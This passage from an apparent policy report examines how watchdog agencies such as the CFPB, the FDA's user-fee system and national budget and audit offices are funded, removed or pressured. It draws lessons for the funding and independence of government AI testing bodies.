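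Staff numbers fell from 1,748 in January 2025 to 1,069 in July 2026, through retirements and voluntary departures. The leadership had first planned to dismiss 88 per cent of the staff, according to American Banker's *CFPB blocks GAO investigators in layoff report*, and a revised plan in 2026 would remove 67 per cent. Jackson's injunction probably saved several hundred jobs, but it could not make staff feel secure enough to stay or make their superiors give them work.

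Some of this is a normal change of policy. A new administration may decide to pursue fewer cases, and the Bureau says it now concentrates on fraud with identifiable victims. It also terminated 16 existing orders against companies between July 2025 and June 2026. National Law Review's *CFPB’s Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* relays the Bureau's explanation that most of these companies had already paid what they owed. But there were significant exceptions, including Navy Federal, a credit union for military families. Popular Information reports that Navy Federal had not paid any of the $80.2 million it owed customers when the Bureau released it from the order. A drop to one new case looks more like a refusal to use the Bureau's powers than a change in priorities.

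Vought's term as acting director expired in August 2026, and Mark Paoletta, the budget office's general counsel, replaced him. A Senate committee then approved the nomination of Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive and former deputy director of the Bureau, by 13 votes to 11. The administration said it had paused the mass dismissals so that Johnson could decide whether to pursue them, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). Democrats complain that Johnson is too close to the industry, and the Bureau's decision in February 2025 to drop a lawsuit accusing Capital One of misleading savers lends some support to that complaint.

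### Who can dismiss the head of an independent agency

The Bureau's designers gave it secure funding and a director whom the president could dismiss only on specified grounds, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court struck down the protection against dismissal in *Seila Law* (2020) but upheld the funding four years later. Presidents could then replace the director freely, even though they could not withhold the Bureau's money. Chopra's term would have run until autumn 2026, so with the protection he could have kept requesting money and opening cases throughout the period when Vought did neither.

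*Seila Law* covered agencies with a single head. Until 2026, multi-member commissions could still rely on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, from dismissal without cause. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two FTC members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, on the grounds that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of any of the faults that the statute required for dismissal, and Slaughter sued.

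The Supreme Court ruled for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must answer for how officials use it and so must be able to remove them. The Court counts the FTC's binding rules, in-house judging and lawsuits against companies as uses of executive power. It overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal, that Congress had created independent commissions since 1887, and that the founders disagreed about the question far more than the majority admitted.

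The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of similar agencies now probably serve at the president's pleasure. Some questions remain open:

- On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's distinct history.
- The Court did not decide how far Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a department head. Older rulings allowed some restrictions on their dismissal.
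- It recognised that some public bodies may hold no executive power, and cited an earlier description of powers "of an investigative and informative nature" as an aid to Congress.

An AI testing body that only ran tests and reported the results might fit this last description. Its lawyers would have a better argument if it worked for Congress, because Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions but may not impose them on the president. The American AI center, whose director the White House reportedly removed after four days, is part of an executive department and signs agreements with companies on the government's behalf. Protection from dismissal would be harder to defend if the center could also license auditors or compel tests. The accident board's status is also in doubt because, although it mostly investigates and makes recommendations,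 it also rules on appeals from pilots who have lost their licences.

Congress can also require Senate approval for a new head, or a minimum number of members before a commission may act. A minimum could backfire for a testing body, because a president who wanted to silence it could dismiss members and leave their seats empty.

### Would an automatic payment have helped?

If the law had required the Federal Reserve to pay the Bureau a quarter of its annual cap every three months, without a request, each payment in fiscal 2026 would have been $116.7 million. The Bureau would have received about $350 million in the first three quarters instead of $220.8 million, and it would not have come close to insolvency in December 2025. The law would also have needed to name the Federal Reserve's revenue as the source, or the dispute over profits could have stopped the automatic payments too.

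An automatic payment would have prevented Vought from cutting off the Bureau's money, but he could still have closed the examinations, dropped the cases and told staff to stop work, leaving the money unspent. Legal duties seem more useful than money against a head who wants the body to do nothing. Jackson could order the Bureau to stay open because Congress had required it to exist and to perform certain functions. A court would have much less to enforce under H.R. 9363, the bill on the American AI center, which says that the director "may" publish an evaluation. If the law instead required the center to test specified kinds of model and publish a summary each time, someone might be able to sue when it stopped.

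Automatic funding would also make a testing body less accountable. The body would receive its money even if its work were careless or abusive, and Congress would have to pass a law to stop the funding. The Bureau's funding cap also rises with inflation but not with its workload. A similar formula would soon leave AI testers short of money if the computing power they need keeps growing as fast as it has.

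The Bureau's critics used to complain that Congress could not restrain an overactive director, and since 2025 Congress has also been unable to make an inactive one act. The Bureau declined to meet GAO's auditors for their first report on its reorganisation, citing litigation, and did not answer their questions about trends in its supervision for the second. Appropriations committees usually respond to such behaviour by attaching conditions to the next year's funding, but the Bureau does not depend on appropriations.

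Ballard Spahr's *The CFPB Has Retreated* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and says the Bureau may not recover its former standing until a new president takes office in January 2029. The new majority can hold hearings, delay nominations and vote to raise the funding cap, but Trump could veto the increase, and no director would have to request the extra money. An annual appropriation would give Congress some bargaining power, although Congress approves the Pentagon's budget each year and still could not make Hegseth restore the testing office's staff.

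## Medicines regulators

Drug companies pay most of the cost of deciding whether their own products are safe and effective enough to sell. In the United States, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge them fees. In 1993, fees covered 7 per cent of what the agency spent on reviewing prescription drugs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). In fiscal 2025, they covered 77 per cent, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

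A company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and American and British AI testing bodies have no such power. The company helps pay the salaries of the FDA's reviewers, and a refusal can cost it years of sales.

### How the American fees work

Each fee law lasts five years. It sets a target for the total fees that the industry must pay in the first year and a formula that adjusts the target for inflation and workload. The target for 2025 was $1.479 billion. The FDA raises 80 per cent of the target from yearly fees on drugs already on the market and 20 per cent from fees on new applications.

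*Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that a company that applied with clinical trial data in 2025 paid $4.3 million. It paid on submission, before it knew the outcome. The yearly fee was about $404,000 for each of 2,781 products. Small businesses can get a waiver for their first application, and many drugs for rare diseases are exempt, so companies paid nothing for about four in ten applications.

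The law fixes the FDA's target income from fees in advance, so approving more drugs spreads the same sum over more products rather than raising the target. The fees also go into a common pool, and the FDA describes them as "not a fee for service".

Congress wanted the fees to add to public money, not replace it. The FDA may collect and spend them only if public funding stays above two minimums, which are based on 1997 levels and rise with inflation. One applies to the agency's general budget for salaries and expenses. The other applies to the public money it spends on drug review, which was $399 million in 2025, against a minimum of $288 million. If that spending had fallen below the minimum, the agency would also have lost its right to the fees, which gives Congress a strong reason not to cut that far. But the minimum does not rise with the number of applications. If Congress had paid only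 the minimum in 2025 and fees had filled the gap, the industry's share of spending on drug review would have been about 84 per cent.

Congress must also state the amount of the fees in each year's appropriation, so the FDA's fee income goes through the annual budget, unlike the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding. The FDA still holds $79 million that it collected above the stated amounts in earlier years and can't spend.

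In return for the fees, the FDA promises to decide on 90 per cent of applications by a deadline. This is ten months for most new drugs and six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement on existing treatments. The agency negotiates these goals with industry and records them in a "commitment letter". Its right to collect fees ends after five years unless Congress passes a new law. Congress has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service.

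### Europe, Britain and Australia

Some other regulators depend on industry even more. In a 2022 investigation for the medical journal *The BMJ*, Maryanne Demasi reported what share of each agency's budget came from industry. This is a broader measure than the one behind the FDA's 77 per cent.

| Regulator | Paid by industry | What the percentage measures |
|---|---|---|
| US Food and Drug Administration, 2025 | 77% | Spending on prescription drug review |
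| US Food and Drug Administration, 2023 | 46% | The whole agency, which also regulates food and tobacco |
| European Medicines Agency, 2022 report | 89% | The agency's budget, part of which it passes to national regulators for their work |
| UK Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, 2022 report | 86% | The agency's budget, including its work on medical devices |
| Australian Therapeutic Goods Administration, 2022 report | 96% | The agency's budget, including its work on medical devices |

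Companies' influence depends on how their money reaches the regulator and what they get in return, so a higher percentage does not by itself mean more influence. Industry could affect a review in four ways, and public funding would remove only some of them.

| Channel | How it could affect a review | Would full public funding remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The agency avoids displeasing the companies that supply its income | Yes |
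| Deadlines | Reviewers approve a drug before they have resolved their doubts | No, if Congress kept the deadlines |
| Renegotiation | Companies help to set the agency's priorities every five years | Mostly, though they could still lobby Congress |
| Staff moves | Reviewers go easy on a possible future employer | No |

### Does the payment buy approval?

The industry argues that fees pay for staff and speed but don't influence the agency's judgement. BIO (2026), the biotechnology trade association, says the fees don't change any safety standard or oblige the FDA to take short cuts. Steven Grossman, a consultant quoted in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*, said the money buys timely reviews and more reviewers but "does not buy yes".

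The fee system gives any single company little financial leverage over the FDA. A hypothetical company with 100 products would pay about $40 million a year, less than 3 per cent of the FDA's fee income. It could not withhold that money to protest against a decision, because the fee is a legal debt and the agency doesn't accept new applications from a company that hasn't paid. At the end of fiscal 2025, companies owed only $6.3 million of that year's annual fees. The FDA also had enough in reserve to cover about eleven and a half weeks of spending.

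Industry complaints are further evidence that the FDA still turns down applications from companies that pay its fees. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects in *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) that the agency sends too many letters declining to approve applications in their current form for drugs that could eventually be approved. A business lobby would have little reason to complain about this if the fees guaranteed approval.

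Approval became more common after 1992. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review written for emergency physicians, reports that the proportion of drugs the agency eventually approved rose from 60 per cent in the early 1990s to 80 per cent by 2000. The increase could reflect more lenient reviewers or better applications, since a large fee discourages companies from submitting weak ones. The effect of the fees is hard to isolate because Congress introduced them in the same law as the deadlines.

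The fees coincided with faster decisions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce puts the average review in 1992 at more than 29 months, compared with a median of 12 months now for standard drugs and 8 for priority drugs. These are different kinds of average, but the improvement is too large to be explained by that difference. Fees and public money together paid for the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff in 2025.

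It is harder to say whether Congress would have paid for this itself. According to the review for emergency physicians, the fees discourage Congress from funding the agency. Yet public spending on drug review was 39 per cent higher in 2025 than in 1997, after adjusting for inflation. Congress has therefore kept funding drug review, although it has let fees pay for most of the growth in spending.

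Fees did not protect the FDA from government job cuts. In April 2025 the administration cut about 3,500 of the agency's posts, according to the medical paper *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*. Staff hours charged to the drug-review programme still rose by 3 per cent that year, so the cuts may have fallen mainly elsewhere. But the fee law gave the FDA no general right to keep its employees, just as a separate appropriation did not protect the Pentagon's weapons testers.

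### Approvals just before a deadline

The best-known evidence of harm concerns deadlines. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared drugs approved shortly before their deadlines with other new drugs. Of the drugs approved near the deadline, 14 per cent later received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3 per cent of the rest.

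The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that an FDA official also pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five warnings, said the FDA's records had missed others, and released his data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected results for 1993 to 2005, 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 5 per cent of 226 others.

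The correction narrowed the gap, but most of it remained. Those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a dispute over a few warnings was serious. The official's objection is hard to reconcile with the corrected data, in which only 28 per cent of the drugs fell near the deadline. The two sides were probably defining "near" differently or counting different rounds of review.

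A later and larger analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), first examined when the FDA approved 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. The approval rate then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth month. There was no such peak before 1992.

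They then studied the later safety record of 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease each one treated, how new that kind of treatment was and how much experience the company had. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs, and those of a safety withdrawal 6.9 times as high. The FDA and the companies also issued more safety alerts about them. A second analysis matched these drugs with similar ones approved at other times.

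Difficult drugs might both take longer to review and cause more problems later, which would produce the same pattern without any rushing. The comparison group partly addresses this because it included drugs the FDA approved after their deadlines, many of which were presumably difficult too. The matching helps only with differences the researchers could measure, so this remains evidence of an association. Carpenter and colleagues also left out rejected drugs, partly because the FDA did not consistently release data on them. The agency posts its reviewers' assessments of drugs it approves, and in 2025 it began publishing many of its rejection letters.

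Some evidence suggests how rushing might cause harm. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff said they had too little time to consult outside advisers and finished drug labels in a hurry. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. A reviewer short of time may reach the right decision on approval but leave an important risk off the label.

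Newer studies also link the timing of approvals to drug safety. In a 2017 paper in the medical journal *JAMA*, Nicholas Downing and colleagues examined 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Seventy-one later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a new black-box warning or an FDA safety announcement. The rate of these problems was 1.9 times as high for drugs approved near the deadline (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). In 2021 the economists Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li reported that drug approvals in several countries surge in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and that drugs approved in those periods had more adverse effects. Companies don't pay for a decision by Christmas, which suggests that time pressure can harm a review even without a fee.

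These studies therefore provide evidence about the effects of the deadline but little about the effects of the fees. Congress could impose the same ten-month limit on a fully taxpayer-funded agency, and reviewers would face the same rush at the end. It could also keep the fees and relax the limit.

Faster review also has large benefits, because patients may die waiting for a new drug. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) used data on drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate both the benefits of faster review and the harm from reduced safety. They estimated that quicker access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs took away at most about 56,000. The second figure rests on the pessimistic assumptions that the 1992 law caused every later safety withdrawal and that nobody had benefited from the withdrawn drugs.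 The net gain was therefore at least about 84,000 years. In a related paper, Philipson and Sun valued the faster reviews at $18 billion to $31 billion and the loss of safety at no more than $16.6 billion.

The estimate of harm is less pessimistic than it looks, because it counts only drugs that left the market and omits the harm from drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings. The calculation also covers the combined effect of fees, staff and deadlines, so it doesn't show whether extra reviewers alone would have achieved most of the gain. Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines may have done more good than harm overall. The two lines of research are compatible, because faster review can save many lives on average even if decisions made in the last weeks before a deadline are worse.

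### The talks for 2027

The current fee law expires on 30 September 2027. The talks on its replacement are the best recent evidence of what companies can obtain by renegotiating.

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, opened the process in July 2025 by saying he would like lower fees, partly to help small companies. Detailed negotiations began that autumn and took 127 sessions, according to Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*. Minutes published by the FDA show that the two sides worked through the commitment letter's wording proposal by proposal. They also discussed the agency's spending. In February 2026 industry negotiators questioned why payroll costs charged to the fees had risen in a year of staff cuts, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *PDUFA VIII*. The question is reasonable because companies pay the fees, but few regulators have to explain their payroll to the companies they assess.

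Patient and consumer groups could comment on the proposals but did not negotiate the text. They attended a separate series of consultation meetings. At the seventh, a half-hour online session on 20 May, officials confirmed that the industry talks had ended (FDA, 2026).

The Trump administration also used the fee talks to seek more early trials in the United States, although the FDA's slides in *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* list "No discussion of policy" among the principles for such talks. According to BioCentury (2026), a proposed $10 million penalty for first testing a drug in humans abroad became a $2 million fee reduction for doing so in the United States. The industry thus influenced the terms of payment, but nothing connects this to the review of any particular drug.

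On 14 August 2026 the FDA published the draft letter, which covers 2028 to 2032. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, describes it as the first such deal in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than the one before it and to provide for less hiring. The current deal provided for 352 new posts. According to Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), the FDA could extend a deadline once if an inspection found manufacturing problems and the company responded to them. It would also arrange an outside assessment of how it handles first reviews. The extension is a modest remedy for rushed decisions because it covers manufacturing problems, not general doubts about a drug's safety.

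According to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026), the FDA must now consider public comments and send the agreement to Congress by 15 January 2027. Congress could still change it. BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants ‘America First’ on the table* (2025) predicts that politicians will be tempted to use the renewal as a bargaining chip because so much depends on it. If Congress did not renew the agency's power to charge fees in time, the agency could no longer collect new fees and would soon exhaust its reserve. Companies' applications would also wait longer, so neither the agency nor the companies can easily abandon the agreement.

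No study reliably measures whether these talks make reviewers more lenient. The legal paper *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* argues that successive agreements have made the FDA's relationship with industry more cooperative. Aducanumab is an Alzheimer's drug that the agency approved in 2021 against the advice of its outside experts. The case raised fair questions about how closely officials had worked with the manufacturer, but the FDA also faced pressure from patients with few other treatments, and would have done so even if it had charged no fees.

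### Reviewers who join the industry

In a 2016 study in *The BMJ*, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced the careers of 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. Twenty-six had left the agency, and 15 of them later worked for or advised drug companies. Prasad later ran the FDA centre that reviews vaccines and other biological products, and left in spring 2026.

The study did not examine whether the 15 treated companies more leniently than their colleagues did. A reviewer who wants a job in industry might avoid making enemies, or might try to build a reputation for finding flaws, since companies need people who can anticipate the agency's objections. Public funding would not change either motive. Higher pay might keep more reviewers at the agency. The fee law provides $4 million a year for hiring and retaining specialists, but this is small compared with a payroll of nearly $1 billion.

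### What would differ for AI testing

The greatest difference from medicines regulators is the number of payers. Five companies have agreements with the American AI center. If they split a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million, and if one refused, the center would lose a fifth of its money. In the earlier hypothetical testing budget, a cut of that size ended all the tests of models as agents. To reduce this danger, proposed levies on AI developers would need both a legal duty to pay and a reserve of several months' spending.

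Pooling the money would also protect an AI testing body from pressure by its funders less than it protects the FDA. An FDA reviewer who rejects a drug disappoints one of hundreds of companies, while an AI tester who reports a dangerous model would embarrass a company that provides a fifth of the testing body's budget. Five companies can agree on a common position more easily than hundreds can, which would strengthen them in any renegotiation, though they might disagree because each would benefit from a report that criticised a rival.

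AI developers also have less reason to pay. A drug company gets access to the American market in return for its fee, whereas an AI company can release a model in the United States or Britain without a testing body's approval. The company could stop paying a voluntary fee at any time. The EU avoids this problem by making its supervision fee for online platforms compulsory.

AI testers may also get only days before a release, too few to finish their slowest tests, while the FDA has at least six months for a review. If AI companies negotiated the deadline in return for their funding, as drug companies do, the agreement could include a limit of only days.

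A rushed AI test would also be harder to detect afterwards. Researchers could link rushed drug approvals to harm because the FDA records the date of each decision, and because doctors and manufacturers report suspected side effects for years after approval. AI testing has no comparable public record of which models testers examined in a hurry and what harm those models later caused.

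## Budget watchdogs and national audit offices

Unlike a drug company, which can't withhold its fees when the FDA rejects one of its products, a government can usually cut the budget of a public body that criticises it. Budget watchdogs and national audit offices therefore offer a more direct test of whether critics lose funding. A budget watchdog checks the government's forecasts, and it estimates what the government's plans will cost before parliament votes on them. A national audit office examines afterwards whether departments spent public money lawfully and well. Like most AI testing bodies, both usually publish judgements that nobody has to act on.

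Kopits (2011), in *Independent Fiscal Institutions*, reports that governments in Canada and Sweden responded to a budget watchdog's criticism by cutting its funding or threatening to. President Hugo Chávez closed Venezuela's watchdog in 2000, after three years. Kopits is an expert, but he has a personal stake because he chaired Hungary's Fiscal Council until the government removed him.

### Hungary's Fiscal Council

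Hungary's parliament created the Fiscal Council in November 2008, during a financial crisis, as part of a programme backed by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the European Union. Earlier governments had published optimistic forecasts and incomplete accounts, and investors had stopped believing them.

The law gave the Council a good deal of independence. Its three members would serve a single term of nine years, longer than two parliamentary terms, and parliament could remove them only for cause. Nobody who had held political office or been active in a party in the four years before appointment could become a member. The Council had its own staff, and other public bodies had to give it data within two weeks of a request. But it couldn't enforce its opinions, and parliament still approved its budget every year.

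In 2009 Hungary's Fiscal Council ran on 710 million forints from the government's general reserve. For 2010 it asked for 900 million to pay for 3 members and 44 staff (Költségvetési Tanács, 2009). Its funding had a separate heading in parliament's section of the national budget, so no ministry controlled it.

The Council criticised the Socialist government of the time for ignoring the new accounting standards. The government dropped a plan to stop reporting the losses of state-owned companies after the Council objected. Kopits writes that nobody tried to influence it through its budget until the Council's last few weeks.

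Those weeks came after Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in the 2010 election. On 8 November, the Council said the 2011 budget bill did not show how the government had reached its main figures, according to MTI's *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* (2010). The Council still expected the deficit to fall, but it considered the government's medium-term projections far too optimistic because they exaggerated how much a flat income tax would help the economy. According to WordDisk's *Fiscal council of Hungary*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, Kopits also pointed out that a clause in the bill kept special "crisis taxes" until the end of 2014, though Orbán had said they would end in January 2013.

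A Fidesz member of parliament then proposed cutting the Council's budget to what Kopits calls an insignificant fraction of its request. According to WordDisk, the cut was from 835 million forints to 10 million (about $49,000), or nearly 99 per cent. The opposition party LMP had just proposed an increase in *Módosító javaslat* (2010), an amendment dated 18 November that would have given the Council another 200 million forints and required it to estimate the cost of the opposition's tax and budget proposals too.

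The government went beyond the cut and proposed disbanding the Council's office. More than 700 academics and public figures signed a petition against the plan, and the heads of the Swedish, British and Dutch watchdogs urged the government not to weaken the Council. Parliament changed the law anyway, and by the end of 2010 the Council had lost its funding, its analysts and most of its duties.

### The Hungarian government's reasons

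General austerity explains very little of the cut to the Council's budget, although the official reason was to save money. Hungary was cutting spending generally, and JFB's *Budget 2011 ambitieux mais contesté* reports planned reductions of 5 to 10 per cent in public service staff and 5 per cent in running costs. A 5 per cent cut would have left the Council with about 793 million forints. The actual cut saved 825 million, less than 0.2 per cent of the 500 billion forint shortfall that the government said it had found in the previous year's budget.

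The economy ministry offered a better argument in January 2011, after parliament had acted. It claimed that without emergency measures the deficit would have reached 7 per cent of national income, against a target of 3.8 per cent. The Hungarian government's *Minefield* said that the Council, with a budget of almost one billion forints, had overlooked this gap. In September 2009 the Council had indeed found nothing in the budget plans that endangered the target.

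The Council deserves criticism for missing such a large gap, but according to the same document, the IMF and Hungary's central bank missed it too. The Council had also warned by March 2010 that the deficit would exceed the target by 0.4 per cent of national income. The government removed all of the Council's analysts, when poor forecasting might have justified hiring better ones.

Hostility to outside checks fits the timing better. On 16 November 2010 parliament took away most of the Constitutional Court's power to strike down budget laws, according to the Centre for Eastern Studies' *Hungary* (2010). The court had just rejected a tax on severance pay. Fidesz also tried to oust the governor of the central bank, but the governor stayed after the European Central Bank objected that this would break the Maastricht Treaty. Kopits concludes that only a similar European rule could have saved the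 Council. The governor's survival is some evidence for this, since the same government wanted to remove both critics and failed only with the one protected by a treaty.

### A council with a veto and no staff

The new Council has an unpaid, part-time chair, who sits with the central bank governor and the president of the State Audit Office. Unlike the old Council, it can stop parliament from adopting a budget by withholding its consent, and the country's president may dissolve parliament if there is no budget by 31 March, according to The Orange Files' *The Budget Council*.

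László Domokos, who headed the State Audit Office and so had a seat on the new Fiscal Council, argues in *Credibility and Flexibility* that the changes strengthened the Council's mandate, with wider powers instead of more institutions. His argument has some force, because a government can ignore an opinion more easily than a veto. But members without analysts have trouble finding the errors that would justify a veto. The Council's *Resolution No 4 on the draft budget bill of 2026* relied on written analyses by the State Audit Office and other bodies. On an earlier budget, the Council had warned that the emergency reserve was low for the risks involved, then consented anyway.

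Even this Council sometimes publishes bad news. *Hungary's Fiscal Council warns severe austerity needed after election-year spending binge* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) says that in December 2025 the Council reported that election-related spending and high deficits had pushed Hungary off the path it had agreed with the EU. The Council also reported that Hungary would need an adjustment worth 1.7 per cent of national income in 2027. A body with little formal protection can therefore still contradict the government, at least on figures that outsiders can also calculate.

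### Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer

Canada's dispute was over a smaller sum and a promised increase. Parliament created the post of Parliamentary Budget Officer in December 2006 but placed it inside the Library of Parliament, according to a history published by the Parliament of Canada. Kevin Page became the first officer in March 2008. He later told MPs that his office expected C$1.8 million in its first year and C$2.8 million in its second, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

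During the 2008 election campaign, Page published an estimate that the war in Afghanistan could cost Canada as much as C$18 billion by 2011. He received a reprimand, according to *Opposition parties defend Page's independence* (Maclean's). His office then did not get the budget increase planned for 2009–10. In January 2009 Page wrote to the opposition leaders about "significant challenges to the independence, resources and operations" of his office, and Maclean's published the letter in *PBOWatch* (2009). Early that year his budget was still C$1.8 million, and his team was small enough that all of them could attend a committee hearing with him.

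The Library denied cutting anything. In testimony published by the Parliament of Canada, its head, William Young, told a committee that Page's office had received a small increase for 2009–10, in line with the rest of the Library, and had to live within its means like every other service. Both accounts can be true, because Page had more money than the year before but roughly a third less than he had planned for.

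It was also unclear who had made the decision. When an MP asked whether the Library or the government was holding back the money, Page replied that he would like a firm answer himself. The Library answered to the Speakers of the two houses, and people disagreed about whether Page reported to them or to the librarian. The opposition considered asking the government for another C$900,000, but Maclean's pointed out in *PBOWatch all roads lead to the library committee find a shortcut* that no law would have required the Library to pass it on to Page. Britain's AI Security Institute has the same weakness, because its parent department may move its money elsewhere.

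In late 2009 Young told a closed meeting that he would recommend the full C$2.8 million for the following year, according to *Budget for 2010 looking good* (2009), a post on a supporters' blog that cites the Ottawa newspaper The Hill Times. Public pressure seems to have restored the money within about a year. The law did not change until 2017, when parliament made the budget officer an independent officer of parliament with an office separate from the Library, so a librarian can no longer divide up the money.

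The evidence of punishment is weaker in Canada than in Hungary. The reprimand shows that someone in authority disliked the timing of the war estimate, but the Library treated Page's budget like those of its other services, and he continued to publish. Even so, a watchdog that loses a promised increase after an unwelcome report may see this as punishment, whatever the librarian intended.

### Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility

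Britain set up its budget watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), in 2010, the year Hungary dismantled its own. The OBR produces the official forecasts for the economy and public finances, which the Treasury used to produce, and judges whether the government is likely to meet its targets.

The Treasury funds the OBR and sets its budget for several years at a time, which makes it harder for the Treasury to punish an unfavourable forecast with a cut the following spring. But the OBR must eventually negotiate its next budget with the department whose plans it assesses. The Chancellor, who runs the Treasury, also nominates the three members of the OBR's governing committee, though the Commons Treasury Committee can veto an appointment or a dismissal.

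In November 2025, outsiders gained access to the OBR's forecast before the Chancellor had delivered her Budget. A minister told the Commons, in a debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *OBR* (2025), that the OBR's own review had found "systemic issues" and called the lapse the worst failure in its 15-year history. The chair, Richard Hughes, resigned on 1 December, less than five months after MPs had approved him for a second term. In her reply, published by HM Treasury (2025), the Chancellor thanked him and promised to respect the OBR's independence.

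Hughes resigned over a security failure, so his departure is poor evidence that ministers punish unwelcome forecasts. The delay in replacing him is better evidence of their control. The Treasury did not start recruiting a successor until 20 February 2026, and MPs were still asking about the delay in mid-June, according to evidence to the Treasury Committee (2026). MPs can veto a candidate, but that does not let them force a Chancellor to propose one.

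Ministers can also change the OBR's work, and a multi-year budget does not prevent this. The UK government's *Draft Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2025) altered the rules on when the OBR assesses the government's targets, to fit a policy of one major budget event a year. The government called the changes small and technical, and fewer changes to tax may well help businesses. But fewer assessments would also give the OBR fewer occasions to report officially that the government is missing its targets.

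### The National Audit Office and its parliamentary commission

Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) gets its budget through a process that largely bypasses ministers. The NAO proposes its own budget. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who use the NAO's reports, questions its leaders about the proposal, and the Treasury sends advice. A separate body of MPs, the Public Accounts Commission, considers their input and presents a final figure to the House of Commons for a vote. The Treasury can argue for a lower sum but can't impose one before MPs see the request. America's transport accident board also sends its own figure to Congress, but the White House still puts a rival figure in the president's budget.

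The 2026–27 budget shows the steps in practice:

1. The National Audit Office's *Estimate memorandum 2026-27* (2026) proposed £153.2 million of audit work. The office expected £40.3 million of income, so it needed £112.9 million from parliament.
2. On 12 February 2026 the committee heard from the office and judged the plans appropriate, in the Public Accounts Committee's *National Audit Office proposed Main Estimate 2026–27* (2026).
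3. On 4 March the Treasury sent its advice, listed as the Public Accounts Commission's *Letter from the Treasury Officer of Accounts to the Chair* (2026).
4. On 22 April the Commons ordered the printing of the National Audit Office's *Main Estimate 2026-27* (2026), which the commission had presented.

The audit office's request was £0.7 million higher than the year before but 1.5 per cent lower after inflation. The office proposed this real-terms cut itself, and nothing connects it to a report that ministers disliked. The office also has a separate request for the advance that funds public bodies until the main vote, according to the UK government's *Vote on Account, 2026-27*.

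This arrangement works well as long as MPs want a strong auditor. In most parliamentary systems the government controls a majority of the legislature, and Kopits argues that watchdogs there need independence from both the government and the legislature. Hungary's Council drew its money from parliament's own budget, and an ordinary member's amendment was enough to remove it. Under the British process, two groups of MPs would have to explain such a cut in public, but a determined majority could overrule them.

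In Australia's lighter version, a joint committee must examine the draft budgets of the national audit office and the parliamentary budget office and make recommendations to both houses. In *Public Accounts and Audit Joint Committee*, Burns (2026) gave the committee's statement for 2026–27 before the government published its budget. The government can still choose a different figure, but MPs can compare it with the committee's recommendation.

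### What audit offices report about interference

Most audit offices are less secure than Britain's. The INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI), which supports national audit offices, surveys them every few years. IDI's *Global SAI Stocktaking Report 2023* (2023) found that their independence had declined for the third survey in a row, and that interference in spending their budgets and planning their audits had increased. (SAI stands for "supreme audit institution", the formal name for a national audit office.)

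*Scanning Supreme Audit Institutions Independence*, an article based on the survey, reports that only 41 per cent of the offices said they had managed their budgets with no interference between 2020 and 2022. The figure was 46 per cent for getting documents on time and 57 per cent for running their own administration. These were the lowest scores in the survey. Most offices could do their formal audit work without serious obstruction, so governments seem to interfere more with the resources for an audit than with the audit itself.

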